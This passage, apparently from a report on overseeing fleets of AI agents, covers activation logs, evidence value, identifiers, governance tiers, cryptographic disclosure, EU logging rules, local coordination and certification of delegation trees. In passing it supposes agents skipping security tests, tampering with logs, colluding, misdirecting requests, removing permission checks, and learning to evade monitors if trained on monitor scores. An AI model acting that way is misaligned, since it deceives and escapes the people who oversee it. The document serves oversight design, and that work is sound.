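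The company could instead run small classifiers on the activations and save only their scores. Ten scores per token would take about 1.3 gigabytes a day, but nobody could analyze the discarded activations later. The scores can also mislead, because a classifier trained on staged examples of collusion may react to the style of those examples. Only whoever runs the model can record activations, and these records need the same protection as the text because they carry information about it.

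### When a new record is worth adding

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström asked which signals an employer should use to set a worker's pay when the worker's effort is hidden. His answer, the informativeness principle, also works as a test for adding a record. Let x be the records the employer already has, y a possible new one and a the worker's conduct. The new record has no value if

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a),

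where f is the probability of seeing x and y together and only the factor h depends on conduct. The existing records then already contain everything that x and y together can reveal about conduct. If the probability does not split up in this way, the new record is worth having, provided it is free. The test also works for an overseer who pays nobody and only decides which agents to restart, since a record that adds nothing about conduct cannot improve a decision that depends on conduct.

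Suppose agents skip the security test on one change in ten. A log from the agent's own software has a gap for 80% of the skipped tests and, because entries sometimes go missing, for 10% of the completed ones. Before anyone checks the log, the odds that a test was skipped are 1 to 9. A gap is eight times as likely after a skipped test as after a completed one, so finding one raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

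The company also has a dashboard that copies this log, so any gap in the log also appears in the dashboard. Seeing the second gap adds no information, and the probability stays at 47%. An overseer who treats the dashboard as independent evidence multiplies the odds by eight again and gets 64 to 9, or 88%. That figure would be right if the second gap were in a separate log on the test server, with gaps that were equally common but arose independently.

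| Records available | Chance of a skipped test if all show a gap | Information about conduct, per change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | 47% | 0.16 bits |
| Agent's log and dashboard copy | 47% | 0.16 bits |
| Agent's log and test-server log | 88% | 0.27 bits |

Knowing for certain whether the agent skipped the test would provide 0.47 bits of information. The dashboard would meet Holmström's criterion if agents could edit the original log but not the copy, because a difference between the two would then reveal tampering.

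A record can be useful even if it contains nothing about any agent. Suppose completed tests go missing from the agent's log only when the logging service is down. If the company also has a list of outages, it can conclude that the agent skipped a test wherever the log has a gap without an outage. The company should therefore judge a new record in combination with those it already has.

Holmström's principle does not settle how much to spend on a record, and it also fits AI agents imperfectly. An employer who follows it would base pay on every informative signal, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises developers to keep the content of agents' messages and the scores from safety monitors out of any reward or training signal, because training on them could teach agents to evade oversight. So the company can use the principle to decide what to record without using all of it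 in training.

### Who is in a position to record

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for records of this kind. They wanted regulators, companies and the public to have more information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, which they call visibility. They assessed three measures (identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs) but called for more research before anyone made them compulsory.

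An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a line in the header of a web request. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can read it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The identifier can also link to an agent card, which might list the tests the underlying model passed, the agent's own tools and goals, and the people and firms behind it.

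Real-time monitoring means checking activity as it happens and blocking it if necessary. The monitor does not have to store anything, just as a chat service can delete abusive messages without archiving conversations. This suits customers who want their data kept confidential, but the monitor catches only what it can recognise immediately, such as a leaked password or an exceeded usage limit.

Activity logs let people investigate later what an agent did. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's effects may appear only after it has stopped running, or after its user has started another agent with the same memory. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agent, and investigators may have to combine logs from several agents. Agents that create other agents complicate this, because there was no reliable way to tell when an agent had done so.

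The deployer, the firm that runs an agent, can see everything that goes into and out of it. A firm that provides a tool sees only the requests to its own service, but these come from the agents of many deployers. A cloud provider can notice that a customer is running something very large. Tool and cloud providers matter for agents that people run on their own or rented hardware, without a deployer. For these agents, Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could refuse requests without an identifier, and that cloud providers could ask large customers to prove that they keep records. An agent could get around the identifier requirement by using a website the way a person does.

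They also warn that records of agents can amount to surveillance of the agents' users. They propose limiting both how many records a person can see and how detailed those records are. In the company, a team leader might see weekly totals, while a security investigator could see named entries for a single incident after someone else approved the request.

### What developers disclose

Public information about these measures was still patchy at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents from the developers' documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. It found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most agents did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were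 AI, so even the simplest form of identifier was not yet standard.

The index measures what developers publish, which may be much less than they record. A developer could keep excellent logs and describe them only to paying customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents experimentally, and they left out agents that companies build for internal use. A buyer who wants to know what a product logs will usually have to ask the vendor. The index's field for the underlying model is useful because it shows that nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a company that buys from several vendors may still have agents that share the same flaws.

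Payments have seen more progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both the buyer's and merchant's banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires adopters to log the full chain of an agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate results.

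### One owner, several owners or no common rules

What an overseer can record depends largely on who owns the other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as the company does. It can see every message, file and tool call on its own systems. It has to request only the data its model vendor holds, such as activations. The main control at this tier is the structured handoff, in which agents pass work to each other by filling in a fixed form instead of writing free text.

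In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask. The report cites a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from this kind of poor coordination. However, a form exposes only missing information, so it would have looked complete if the chatbot had filled in the wrong airport.

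The report also proposes a handoff schema with fields for the objective, the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context. An overseer can then follow the work without opening the messages, which also protects private data. The same entries provide most of a graph of the agents' interactions, with a link for every handoff. To complete the graph, the company would have to add the interactions that happen through shared files. It could then see when one agent becomes unusually central. Reviewers may still not be able to make good use of such displays.

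A company can also leave this tier without noticing. If it opens a support chat to the public and a customer sends an agent to use it, the system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

In the second tier, federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, as on a marketplace. Each organisation sees only its own agents and whatever the others send it. It must request anything else, including the others' logs, so the parties should secure that right when they write the agreement. If a faulty order passes through five firms, and each independently has a 90% chance of producing a usable log, investigators get the full chain of logs only 59% of the time.

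The report therefore proposes common identities for agents, a shared log that reveals tampering, and signed records from each participant. A signature stops the participant from changing its account later, though it does not prove that the action happened. Data can also carry a tag showing where it came from, so that investigators can trace a malicious instruction to its source. Common message forms also help, although one firm may use a "deadline" field for the day of dispatch and another for the day of arrival. Only the operator of the shared environment can assemble the whole interaction graph, so the rules have to require participants to share data with the operator.

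In the third tier, open environments, agents interact with strangers on the internet under no common authority. The overseer still sees its own agents and what they receive, and it can ask strangers for credentials but cannot make them answer. The report advises treating every counterparty as untrusted, interacting only through infrastructure the organisation trusts, logging what outside tools return, and limiting what an agent can do and how much it can spend. It also suggests giving one's own agents credentials that others can check.

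Even simple counts are unreliable here. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Ninety good reviews of a trading partner might therefore come from one person. No intermediary platform builds an interaction graph. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

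The report presents its controls as options and gives few measurements of how well they work. The case for them is strongest in the first tier, where one organisation can put them all in place and check the results.

### Proving a property without handing over the data

Firms that will not share their logs may still be willing to prove certain facts about them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this selective disclosure and gives the example of an agent that proves it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance.

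A simple way to do this uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number and is practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a procurement agent may spend up to $20,000, and a seller wants to know that the agent can spend at least $15,000. The agent's company picks a long random number, hashes it 20 times, signs the result and gives the agent the original number. The agent hashes that number five times and sends the outcome to the seller. The seller hashes it 15 more times and gets the signed result, which proves that the agent's limit is at least $15,000.

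The seller cannot tell how many times the agent had already hashed the number, so the actual limit stays private. The agent also cannot pretend to have a limit of $21,000, because it would need a number that hashes to the original one. Zero-knowledge proofs extend the idea to more complicated statements, but they take more computation. In every case the receiver gets little more than a yes or no, which is at most one bit and often all the decision requires.

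A related method proves that an entry belongs to a log without revealing the other entries. The company hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, which it publishes. If a day's log has a million entries, the company can later prove that any one was included by handing over that entry and 20 hashes (about 640 bytes). If it alters an entry afterwards, the log no longer matches the published value.

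These proofs show that a statement matches the signed or published data, but they don't show that the data are true or complete. A company that never logged an event can still produce valid proofs about everything else. The procurement agent could promise the same $15,000 to two sellers. If its company lowers the limit to $10,000, the old signature still supports a claim of $15,000. Current decentralised systems deal with outdated credentials by making them expire quickly, which the Australian report describes as a poor fit for agents that run for a long time.

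### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act directly requires logging, but this requirement does not apply yet. Article 12 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*) requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. Related articles require the logs to be kept for at least six months.

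These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. The EU has since postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) described as in force on 29 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation.

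Even then, many fleets may fall outside the logging duty. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The duty would probably not cover the company's coding agents, but it could well cover agents that sort its job applications. Article 12 also sets out what the logs are for but does not list every field, so it is unclear whether they must show how agents delegated work to each other.

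Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance when an agent has access to files about identifiable people. Some industries also have their own rules. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain volume so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A European software company may currently face stricter limits on keeping personal data than requirements to log its agents. It could delete message text after a month but keep the much smaller records of identity, permissions and delegation longer, with employees' names stored separately.

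## Deciding whether agents can be steered by local exchange alone

An overseer needs far less information if agents can solve a problem with their neighbours. Nobody then has to copy every record to one place or wait for a central decision. But neighbours can fix only the problems they can recognise, so the overseer has to know which problems extend beyond neighbouring agents before deciding what to leave to them.

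### Keeping a beam straight

In the 1990s, Hogg and Huberman, in *Controlling Smart Matter*, compared several ways to control a material containing many tiny sensors and actuators. Their test case is a chain of elements joined by springs and fixed at both ends, which behaves like a beam that buckles under too much weight. A sideways force pushes each element out of line and grows as the element moves farther. Every element has a sensor, a small controller and an actuator that can push it back.

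The chain can bend in many patterns, from one broad arch to a tight zigzag. The springs flatten the tight patterns without help, so only the two broadest patterns grow in the main comparison. Each controller estimates how far these two patterns have displaced its element and pushes back in proportion. Under global control, each controller receives the position of every element, and under local control it receives only the position of its own. In a hierarchy, it receives its own element's position and the average positions of successively larger groups containing that element, such as groups of two, four and eight.

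All these arrangements can keep the chain straight, and they need the same minimum response. In a chain of eight elements, a controller must push back with a force of at least 0.68 per unit of displacement. The arrangements differ in how much effort they waste. A controller that measures only its own element cannot distinguish a dangerous arch from a harmless zigzag, so it wastes effort pushing against the zigzag too.

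Hogg and Huberman measure the effort by the size of a matrix that lists how strongly each push depends on each element's position. By their formulas, local control of N elements needs a matrix √(N/2) times as large as global control, which is twice as large for eight elements and 22 times as large for 1,000. The hierarchies fell in between.

Local control works here partly because someone who understood the whole chain chose in advance how strong the response should be. The company can do the same when it writes standing rules for its agents. An agent can follow a well-chosen limit on the size of its edits without knowing why the limit suits the fleet.

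Hogg and Huberman also added random errors to the sensors, the actuators and the controllers' model of the chain. General results on large random systems suggest that global control should be the most sensitive to such errors, because an error in any of its many connections can disrupt the whole system. In a simulated chain of eight elements, however, local control was the most sensitive, because it used larger forces and the errors grew with the forces. Eight elements are too few to show which effect dominates in a large system.

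Old information also causes problems, because a controller that corrects for an outdated position can make a wobble worse. Information from distant elements usually takes longer to arrive, but broad patterns also change more slowly, so the upper levels of a hierarchy can use older averages. The company could probably update its fleet-wide failure rate once an hour, while two agents editing the same file need to see each other's changes immediately.

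A hierarchy has a weakness at its internal borders. In a chain of 27 elements grouped in threes at each level, elements 9 and 10 are neighbours, but the smallest group that contains both is the whole chain. When a bend crossed that border, the surrounding elements helped less than they did when each controller had groups centred on itself. Two coding agents that share a file but report to different teams are in the same position as elements 9 and 10.

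### How fast influence fades with distance

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) calculated how much an agent loses by ignoring distant parts of a network in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. In their model, each agent chooses its action from its own state alone and earns a reward that depends on that state and action. Its next state depends on its action and on the current states of its neighbours. A reward t steps from now is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

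An agent's value function, Qᵢ, gives the total discounted reward it can expect when the whole network starts in state s and takes actions a. Suppose s′ and a′ are identical to s and a for every agent within κ links of agent i, but may differ in any way beyond that. The value function has the exponential decay property if, in all such cases,

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ cρ^(κ+1),

where c is a constant and ρ is less than 1. Each further link that an agent takes into account then reduces the possible error by the same factor.

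The property always holds in this model with ρ = γ, because influence travels only one link per step. A change more than κ links away cannot affect agent i's state or action until step κ + 1, so its rewards up to step κ have the same expected value as before. From then on, each reward can differ by at most the largest possible reward, r, discounted by γᵗ. Adding up all these differences gives at most

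rγ^(κ+1) + rγ^(κ+2) + … = rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

An agent can earn at most r/(1 − γ) in total, so the error is at most a fraction γ^(κ+1) of that maximum. To keep it below 1%, an agent with γ = 0.5 has to look 6 links away, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.8%. With γ = 0.9 it has to look 43 links away.

How many agents this involves depends on the shape of the network. On a line, an agent has 12 others within 6 links. In a random network of 1,000 agents with ten links each, an agent has about 600 others within 3 links and practically all of them within 4.

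| Discount factor | Links needed for a 1% error | Other agents within reach on a long line | Other agents within reach in the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 999 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 86 | 999 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 916 | 999 |

In the random network, an agent's "local" information must cover every agent to reach this accuracy. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses its advantage in dense networks. Even on a line, the method can require a lot of memory. If each agent has two states and two actions, a table that covers an agent and the 12 nearest to it has 4¹³ entries, or about 67 million. A table for 87 agents would be impossible to store.

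These distances are worst cases. If the effect of the agents' starting point wears off quickly, influence fades faster and ρ falls to γμ, where μ measures how much of that effect remains after each step. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, an agent may need to look only 4 links away instead of 43.

The learning method that Qu and colleagues built on this property also did well with short distances. In one test, eight agents stood in a line and only the first could earn a reward, which depended on all the others passing along the right state. With γ = 0.7, using information from one link away brought most of the benefit, and the gap to the best possible result shrank roughly exponentially up to four links. Beyond that, the larger tables were harder to learn and the remaining gains were too small to measure. The agents exchanged information only while they learned, and afterwards each acted on its own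 state alone. In general, the method guarantees only that small adjustments to the learned policy will bring little further improvement, so a very different policy may be much better.

For an overseer, the more serious limitation is that the guarantee depends heavily on discounting. A distant fault may do as much damage as a nearby one, but the damage arrives later, and the formula gives later damage less weight. At γ = 0.9, a leak of customer records 44 steps from now counts for about 1% of a leak today. A company that cares equally about both leaks has to set γ close to 1, and the guarantee then covers hardly any networks.

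Without discounting, the agents' influence on one another has to weaken with distance. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) in which agents maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It uses a condition from later work by Qu's group. For each agent, the condition sums the most that a change in each neighbour's state could shift the probabilities of the agent's next state, plus the most that a change in the agent's own state and action could shift them. If no agent's total exceeds some ρ below 1, exponential decay holds with that ρ.

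An agent with eight neighbours would meet the condition if each neighbour could shift the probabilities by at most 10 percentage points and the agent's own state and action could together shift them by another 10, for a total of 0.9. Coding agents will rarely come close to this. An agent that keeps notes carries its own state into the next step almost unchanged, which can bring the total to 1 even without the neighbours' influence. Always copying a certain file from a neighbour can also bring the total to 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so influence may still fade in a fleet that fails it, but the company would have to measure whether it does.

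### When a price is enough

Some changes affect everyone, yet nobody needs to know much about them. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, gave the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users all over the world use less, without needing to know which happened. Each combines the price with knowledge nobody else has, such as whether their own factory could use aluminium instead.

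Leonid Hurwicz made this a mathematical problem by asking how many numbers people must exchange so that each, knowing only their own circumstances, can confirm their part of an efficient allocation. Work by Hurwicz and by Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in the 1970s showed that, in a standard market economy, no method can do this with fewer numbers than competitive prices and the accompanying trades.

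Suppose the company gives its 1,000 agents budgets to buy or sell test-server time and memory. Each resource has a price, and each agent states how much of each resource it will buy or sell, which makes 2,002 numbers. Because total purchases of each resource must equal total sales, one agent's amount for each can be calculated from the others. So 2,000 numbers are enough, or two per agent, however complicated the agents' reasons for wanting the resources.

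This result covers only how many numbers are needed to confirm the right prices, and finding those prices may take many rounds of offers. It also assumes that resources are divisible, that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and that agents affect each other only through trade. The last assumption often fails in a shared workspace. For example, an agent that removes a permission check may use less test time and pay less for it, but no price for test time reflects the harm to the forty agents that build on its code.

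The number of prices needed also becomes unmanageable when items are worth more together than apart. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006) that a method for dividing L indivisible items efficiently between two agents, whatever their preferences, may have to reveal a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles. For 20 items, this comes to 1,048,575 prices. Twenty files are enough to cause this problem if the company lets agents reserve files for exclusive editing, because an agent that has to change both the login module and the user database gains little from reserving only one.

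The proof takes an agent that gains v(S) from any bundle S and constructs a second agent that values any bundle T at v(all items) − v(all items except T). For example, if the first agent values either of two files alone at 1 and both together at 5, the second values either file alone at 4 and both at 5. Their gains add up to 5 however they divide the files, so every division is equally good.

Suppose that two such pairs, one built from v and the other from w, exchange the same messages and reach the same division. If the pairs swapped their second agents, the messages would stay the same, because each agent responds only to its own values and the messages it receives. The division must therefore be efficient for the mixed pairs too. Algebraically, this is possible only if v and w are identical. Every possible v therefore needs its own set of messages, and v contains a separate number for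 each of the 2^L − 1 bundles.

A central scheduler faces the same obstacle, because it would have to learn the agents' values from the agents themselves. It has an advantage only if it already knows those values from another source. The theorem also assumes that agents answer honestly, and giving them a reason to be honest can require more communication.

Accepting a rough answer may not reduce communication much. With two agents, giving all the items to whichever one values them most always achieves at least half of the best possible total. But Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. The company can avoid these worst cases by limiting the dependencies between its files. If the 20 files form four groups of five, and a file's value depends only on others in its group, 4 × 31 = 124 prices are enough.

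### Language-model agents that see only their neighbours

In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can find what they need by asking other agents. They built networks of between 10 and 1,000 agents, averaging about six links per agent, and gave each digital tool to exactly one agent. Each tool turned text into a code that nobody could work out without the owner's secret key, so an agent could not guess the answer or rely on general knowledge.

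One agent receives a task that lists the tools required. The simplest tasks apply one to three tools to a piece of text, and harder ones feed the results into further tools. The agent can see its own tools and its immediate neighbours, but not the layout of the network or which tools other agents have. Agents that receive a request can reject it, return a result, forward it to neighbours, or return one result and forward the rest. The task counts as solved only if the final answer is exactly right.

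Without guidance, the agents failed at almost every task, even though a route to each tool always existed because every network was connected. These routes were usually short. Among 1,000 agents, the average distance between two agents was about 4 links in the random network and 3.4 in one with a few highly connected hubs.

| What the agents had or did | Tasks solved | Efficiency score (out of 100) |
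|---|---|---|
| Current local information only | 5.2% | 37.5 |
| The same, with a record of earlier contacts | 5.0% | 36.1 |
| Instructions to seek and offer help | 7.8% | 60.3 |
| Correct routes, given to the first agent only | 33.6% | 68.7 |
| Every request forwarded to all neighbours | 40.6% | 45.7 |
| GraphHarness, the researchers' own method | 53.7% | 71.5 |

In the fourth row, the first agent knew who owned each tool and how to reach the owner, yet two tasks in three still failed. Missing information therefore explains only part of the problem. The agents along the way also made their own decisions about each request, and the results had to come back and go into the next tool in the right order.

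Errors build up quickly under these conditions. If each agent passes a request to the right neighbour 90% of the time, a request that has to cross four links arrives 66% of the time. A task that needs three tools, each four links away, gets all three requests through only 28% of the time. Agents could forward each request to all their neighbours instead, but with six links per agent, a single request can then generate 936 messages within four links.

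GraphHarness helps agents decide where to send requests. Before the test, neighbours exchange short notes over several rounds on what they can reach, so knowledge of distant tools spreads without any agent holding a complete map. Agents then update their notes as requests succeed or fail. They solved 33.8% of tasks with the advance exchange alone and 20.6% with the updates alone. Cheng and colleagues' headline gain of 48.5 percentage points is over agents that had only current local information. The gain over forwarding everything to everyone is 13 points.

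The method depends heavily on every agent doing its part. When one agent deliberately sent requests to the least promising neighbour, the share of solved tasks fell from 53.7% to 22.5%. With three such agents it fell to 3.2%. Honest disagreement also lowered success. When agents on a ring, where each has two neighbours, were given two sources of directions, the success rate was 53.7% if the sources agreed and 27.2% if they pointed in opposite directions. The 53.7% is identical to the headline score even though the ring is a different network, so the comparison may not be like for like.

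The paper has other inconsistencies. The number of tasks is 160 in the introduction but 140 in later sections, and the discussion of the results describes settings missing from the main table. The tool bank contains more than 100,000 tools, but according to the appendix, each network has only 372. The untrained agents in the main table all run on Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small model, and stronger models may do much better. The researchers also trained an even smaller model on the task, and its best version solved 5.7%. The main table gives each method a single score across all network sizes, so it doesn't show how quickly performance falls as a network grows.

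The company owns the whole fleet, so it can avoid this problem by publishing a directory of tools and their owners. At ten words per tool, a directory of 372 tools would be under 4,000 words, and agents could search a longer one without reading all of it. Searching from neighbour to neighbour makes more sense when agents have different owners, who may not want to reveal what they have.

### Agents that settle for the worse option

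Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that a directory would not fix, because the agents already know everything. Two agents repeatedly choose between options a and b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. They share the reward, so neither has any reason to deceive the other.

Let p be the probability that the first agent chooses a, and q the probability that the second does. Their average reward is

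J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the first agent raises p slightly, J changes at a rate of 3q − 1. So when the second agent chooses *a* less than a third of the time, the first does better by choosing *a* less often, and vice versa. Two agents that both start below one third therefore push each other towards *b* and end up with a reward of 1, which neither can improve alone. If they learn at the same speed from random starting habits, they end up with this reward from about 22% of starting points.

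Larger groups are more likely to get stuck. Suppose ten agents earn a reward only when all of them agree, agreeing on a is still worth twice as much as agreeing on the alternative, and all start with the same habit. Each agent must already choose a more than 48% of the time before moving further towards a increases its expected reward, so existing habits matter far more than a's advantage. A fleet could keep using an awkward log format for the same reason, even if every agent would benefit from a change.

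A central learner that chose both agents' actions together would find the better option. The company can get the same result more simply by announcing that everyone should use a, which takes one bit. The overseer can send this message without watching any of the agents, provided it knows which option is better.

Zhang and colleagues also consider agents that cannot see the whole situation. Such an agent learns from an average over circumstances it can't tell apart, and may stop adjusting even though it could do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. So when a fleet's agents stop adjusting, an overseer can't conclude that they have found good policies, or even that each is doing the best it can given what the others do.

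The paper's remedy is a bonus for keeping choices varied, which makes agents try both options for longer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough bonus and enough exploration, local learning gets close to the best policy for the combined goal of reward and variety. The remaining error depends on the amount of data and on how much each agent ignores. In the two-agent example, a bonus weight of 0.8 removes the trap, but the agents then choose option a only about 89% of the time and earn an average reward of 1.59 instead of 2.

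### Testing a fleet before relying on local exchange

The company can find out how far a particular kind of problem reaches by experimenting on a copy of the fleet. It picks an agent and a distance, such as two links, and changes something further away, for example by planting a faulty module. Everything within two links starts out the same. It then compares the agent's work with and without the change. The runs have to be long enough for the influence to arrive, since a fault three links away may not affect the agent for the first few rounds.

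Language-model agents vary from run to run, so a single comparison proves little. The company needs about 700 runs of each kind to reliably detect a rise in an agent's failure rate from 10% to 15%. If the distant change makes no important difference, the agent can manage with what it learns within two links. In the company's fleet, where each agent has eight neighbours, at most 65 agents are within two links, including the agent itself. If changes stop making an important difference only beyond four links, and the links are random, about 95% of the fleet is within that distance and the company might as well use global information.

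When distant changes do matter, the company can repeat the test and give the agent a short summary, such as a price or an entry in a directory. If the agent then copes as well as before, the company needs to distribute only the summary. It should also run the test with one neighbour that misdirects requests, because an arrangement that works among reliable agents may stop working when one of them fails. Likely results for some of the fleet's decisions follow.

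| Decision | What agents need from beyond their neighbours | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Combining two edits to a rarely used file | Nothing | The two agents settle it |
| Sharing test-server time | A price | Agents decide how much to buy |
| Finding the owner of a tool | A directory entry | Agents look it up |
| Choosing a common log format | The name of the format | The overseer announces it |
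| Reserving 20 interdependent files | Up to a million bundle prices | The company separates the files or accepts a rough solution |
| Changing a configuration file that every agent reads | The condition of the whole fleet | The overseer approves the change |

The company has to repeat these tests when the links change. If one agent goes from eight neighbours to three hundred, all of its neighbours are then within two links of each other, so each neighbour's two-link view grows from 65 agents to more than 300.

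## Verifying a property of the whole network by local checks

An overseer may need to verify that agents follow certain rules even if it doesn't want to direct their work. For example, a company may let its agents hand tasks to one another freely but still need to know that every agent is acting on someone's authority. Verifying such a rule can take far less information than deciding what each agent should do, and with a little help the agents can verify it among themselves.

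Nodes that check only their own neighbourhood cannot verify some properties of the whole network without extra information. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2021) gives the example of a network that is either a line or a ring. A node in the middle of a long line has two neighbours, as does every node in a ring, so no local test can accept all lines and reject all rings.

Local certification solves this by giving each node a certificate, a short label with information about the rest of the network. Each node compares its certificate with its neighbours' and then accepts or rejects. A certification scheme, also known as a proof-labelling scheme, has to meet two conditions:

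- If the rule holds, there is a set of certificates with which every node accepts.
- If the rule is broken, at least one node rejects, whatever certificates the nodes have.

The second condition means that nobody has to trust the issuer of the certificates. As long as the nodes check honestly, even an attacker who writes every certificate can't get a violation of the rule accepted. The idea comes from research on networks that repair themselves after faults, where a node that rejects can trigger a reset.

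### A delegation tree with 20-bit certificates

Suppose an employee authorises one of the company's agents to carry out a large project. This agent, the root, passes parts of the project to other agents, which delegate in turn until all 1,000 have work. Every agent except the root should have exactly one delegator, and following the delegations upwards from any agent should lead to the root.

Each certificate holds the root's identity number and the agent's distance from the root, counted in delegations. Both take about 10 bits, so a certificate has about 20. An agent accepts if its certificate passes three checks:

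1. It names the same root as the certificates of all the agent's neighbours.
2. If the distance is 0, the agent has no delegator and its own number is the root's.
3. If the distance is more than 0, the agent has a delegator whose distance is exactly one less.

In a correct tree, all 1,000 agents accept. Suppose that agent 12 delegates to agent 40, agent 40 to agent 77, and agent 77 back to agent 12, so their work does not trace back to anyone with authority. If their certificates give distances of 5, 6 and 7, agents 40 and 77 accept. Agent 12 rejects, because its delegator, agent 77, has distance 7 and should have 4.

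No other distances would let a loop of delegations pass the checks. An agent with the smallest distance in the loop has a delegator that is also in the loop, so the delegator's distance cannot be one less. If the smallest distance is 0, the agent fails the second check because it has a delegator.

Each certificate includes the root's number so that the agents can detect a fleet that has several roots but no loop. Two roots can both pass the second check only if their certificates contain different root numbers. On any path of links between them, the number must then change between two neighbouring agents, and both of those agents reject. If every agent accepts, the overseer can read the root's number from any certificate and confirm that it belongs to the agent the employee authorised.

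The overseer needs all 1,000 verdicts because one agent's acceptance proves little. Agents 40 and 77, for example, accepted even though their own work had no valid authority.

With a verified tree, the agents can also certify a total. Suppose the company allows 40 agents to open customer records. Each certificate gets another 10-bit number, which counts the agents with access at or below its holder in the tree. If an agent has access itself and its three delegates have the numbers 4, 0 and 7, its own number must be 12. If every agent accepts, the root's number is the total for the fleet.

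### How much the certificates save

Recording which of 1,000 agents are linked to each other takes 499,500 bits, one for each pair. A company that put this record in every certificate could certify any rule that a program can check. Each agent would confirm that its neighbours had the same record and that its own links appeared correctly in it, then test the rule on the recorded network. But the fleet would store about 62 megabytes of certificates, compared with 2.5 kilobytes for the delegation tree.

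This comparison overstates the advantage of the certificates, because a central checker doesn't need a list of absent links. *When Distributed Computation is Communication Expensive* (2013) describes a central test for cycles that needs less communication. A network with at least as many links as nodes must contain a cycle, and if there are fewer links, the nodes can send the full list of them to one place. For the company, that list has at most 999 links at 20 bits each, or about 20,000 bits, the same as all the certificates together.

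A company that owns all its agents can therefore check the tree centrally using about the same amount of information. Certificates are more useful when nobody is allowed to collect the list, for example when agents from several firms delegate to one another on a marketplace. They also make the check fast, since each agent exchanges messages with its neighbours only once. Without certificates, the number of rounds needed grows with log n, even for a rough test that only has to distinguish cycle-free networks from those far from cycle-free, according to *Fast Distributed Algorithms for Testing Graph Properties* (2016).

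### Why some rules need larger certificates

Feuilloley lists the certificate sizes that various properties require. The table translates some of these properties into rules for a fleet of n agents. Doubling the fleet adds about two bits to the delegation certificate, whose size is of order log n, but makes a certificate of order n² four times as large.

| Rule | Certificate size |
|---|---|
| No agent reviews work by an agent that runs on the same model | None |
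| The agents can be split into k shifts so that no two linked agents share a shift | Order log k |
| The delegations form a single tree | Order log n |
| Any two agents are within k links of each other | Between order n/k and order n log n |
| The agents cannot be split into three such shifts | Between order n²/log n and order n² |
| The network is symmetric, so some agents could swap places without changing the pattern of links | Order n² |

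An agent can check the first rule just by looking at its neighbours. For the second rule, the certificate only has to give the agent's shift. *Local certification of local properties* (Bousquet and Feuilloley, 2023) proves that no shorter certificate works when nodes have no identity numbers, so four shifts need exactly two bits.

The size of a certificate measures how global a rule is because an agent learns about distant parts of the network only from the certificates. For example, four bits are too few for the delegation tree. If the 1,000 agents form a chain in which each delegates to the next, four-bit certificates allow 16 × 16 = 256 combinations on neighbouring agents. The chain has 999 links, so several must have the same combination. Cutting the chain at two of these links and joining the ends of the middle piece forms a ring. Every agent in the ring sees the same certificates as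 before and accepts, although the ring has no root.

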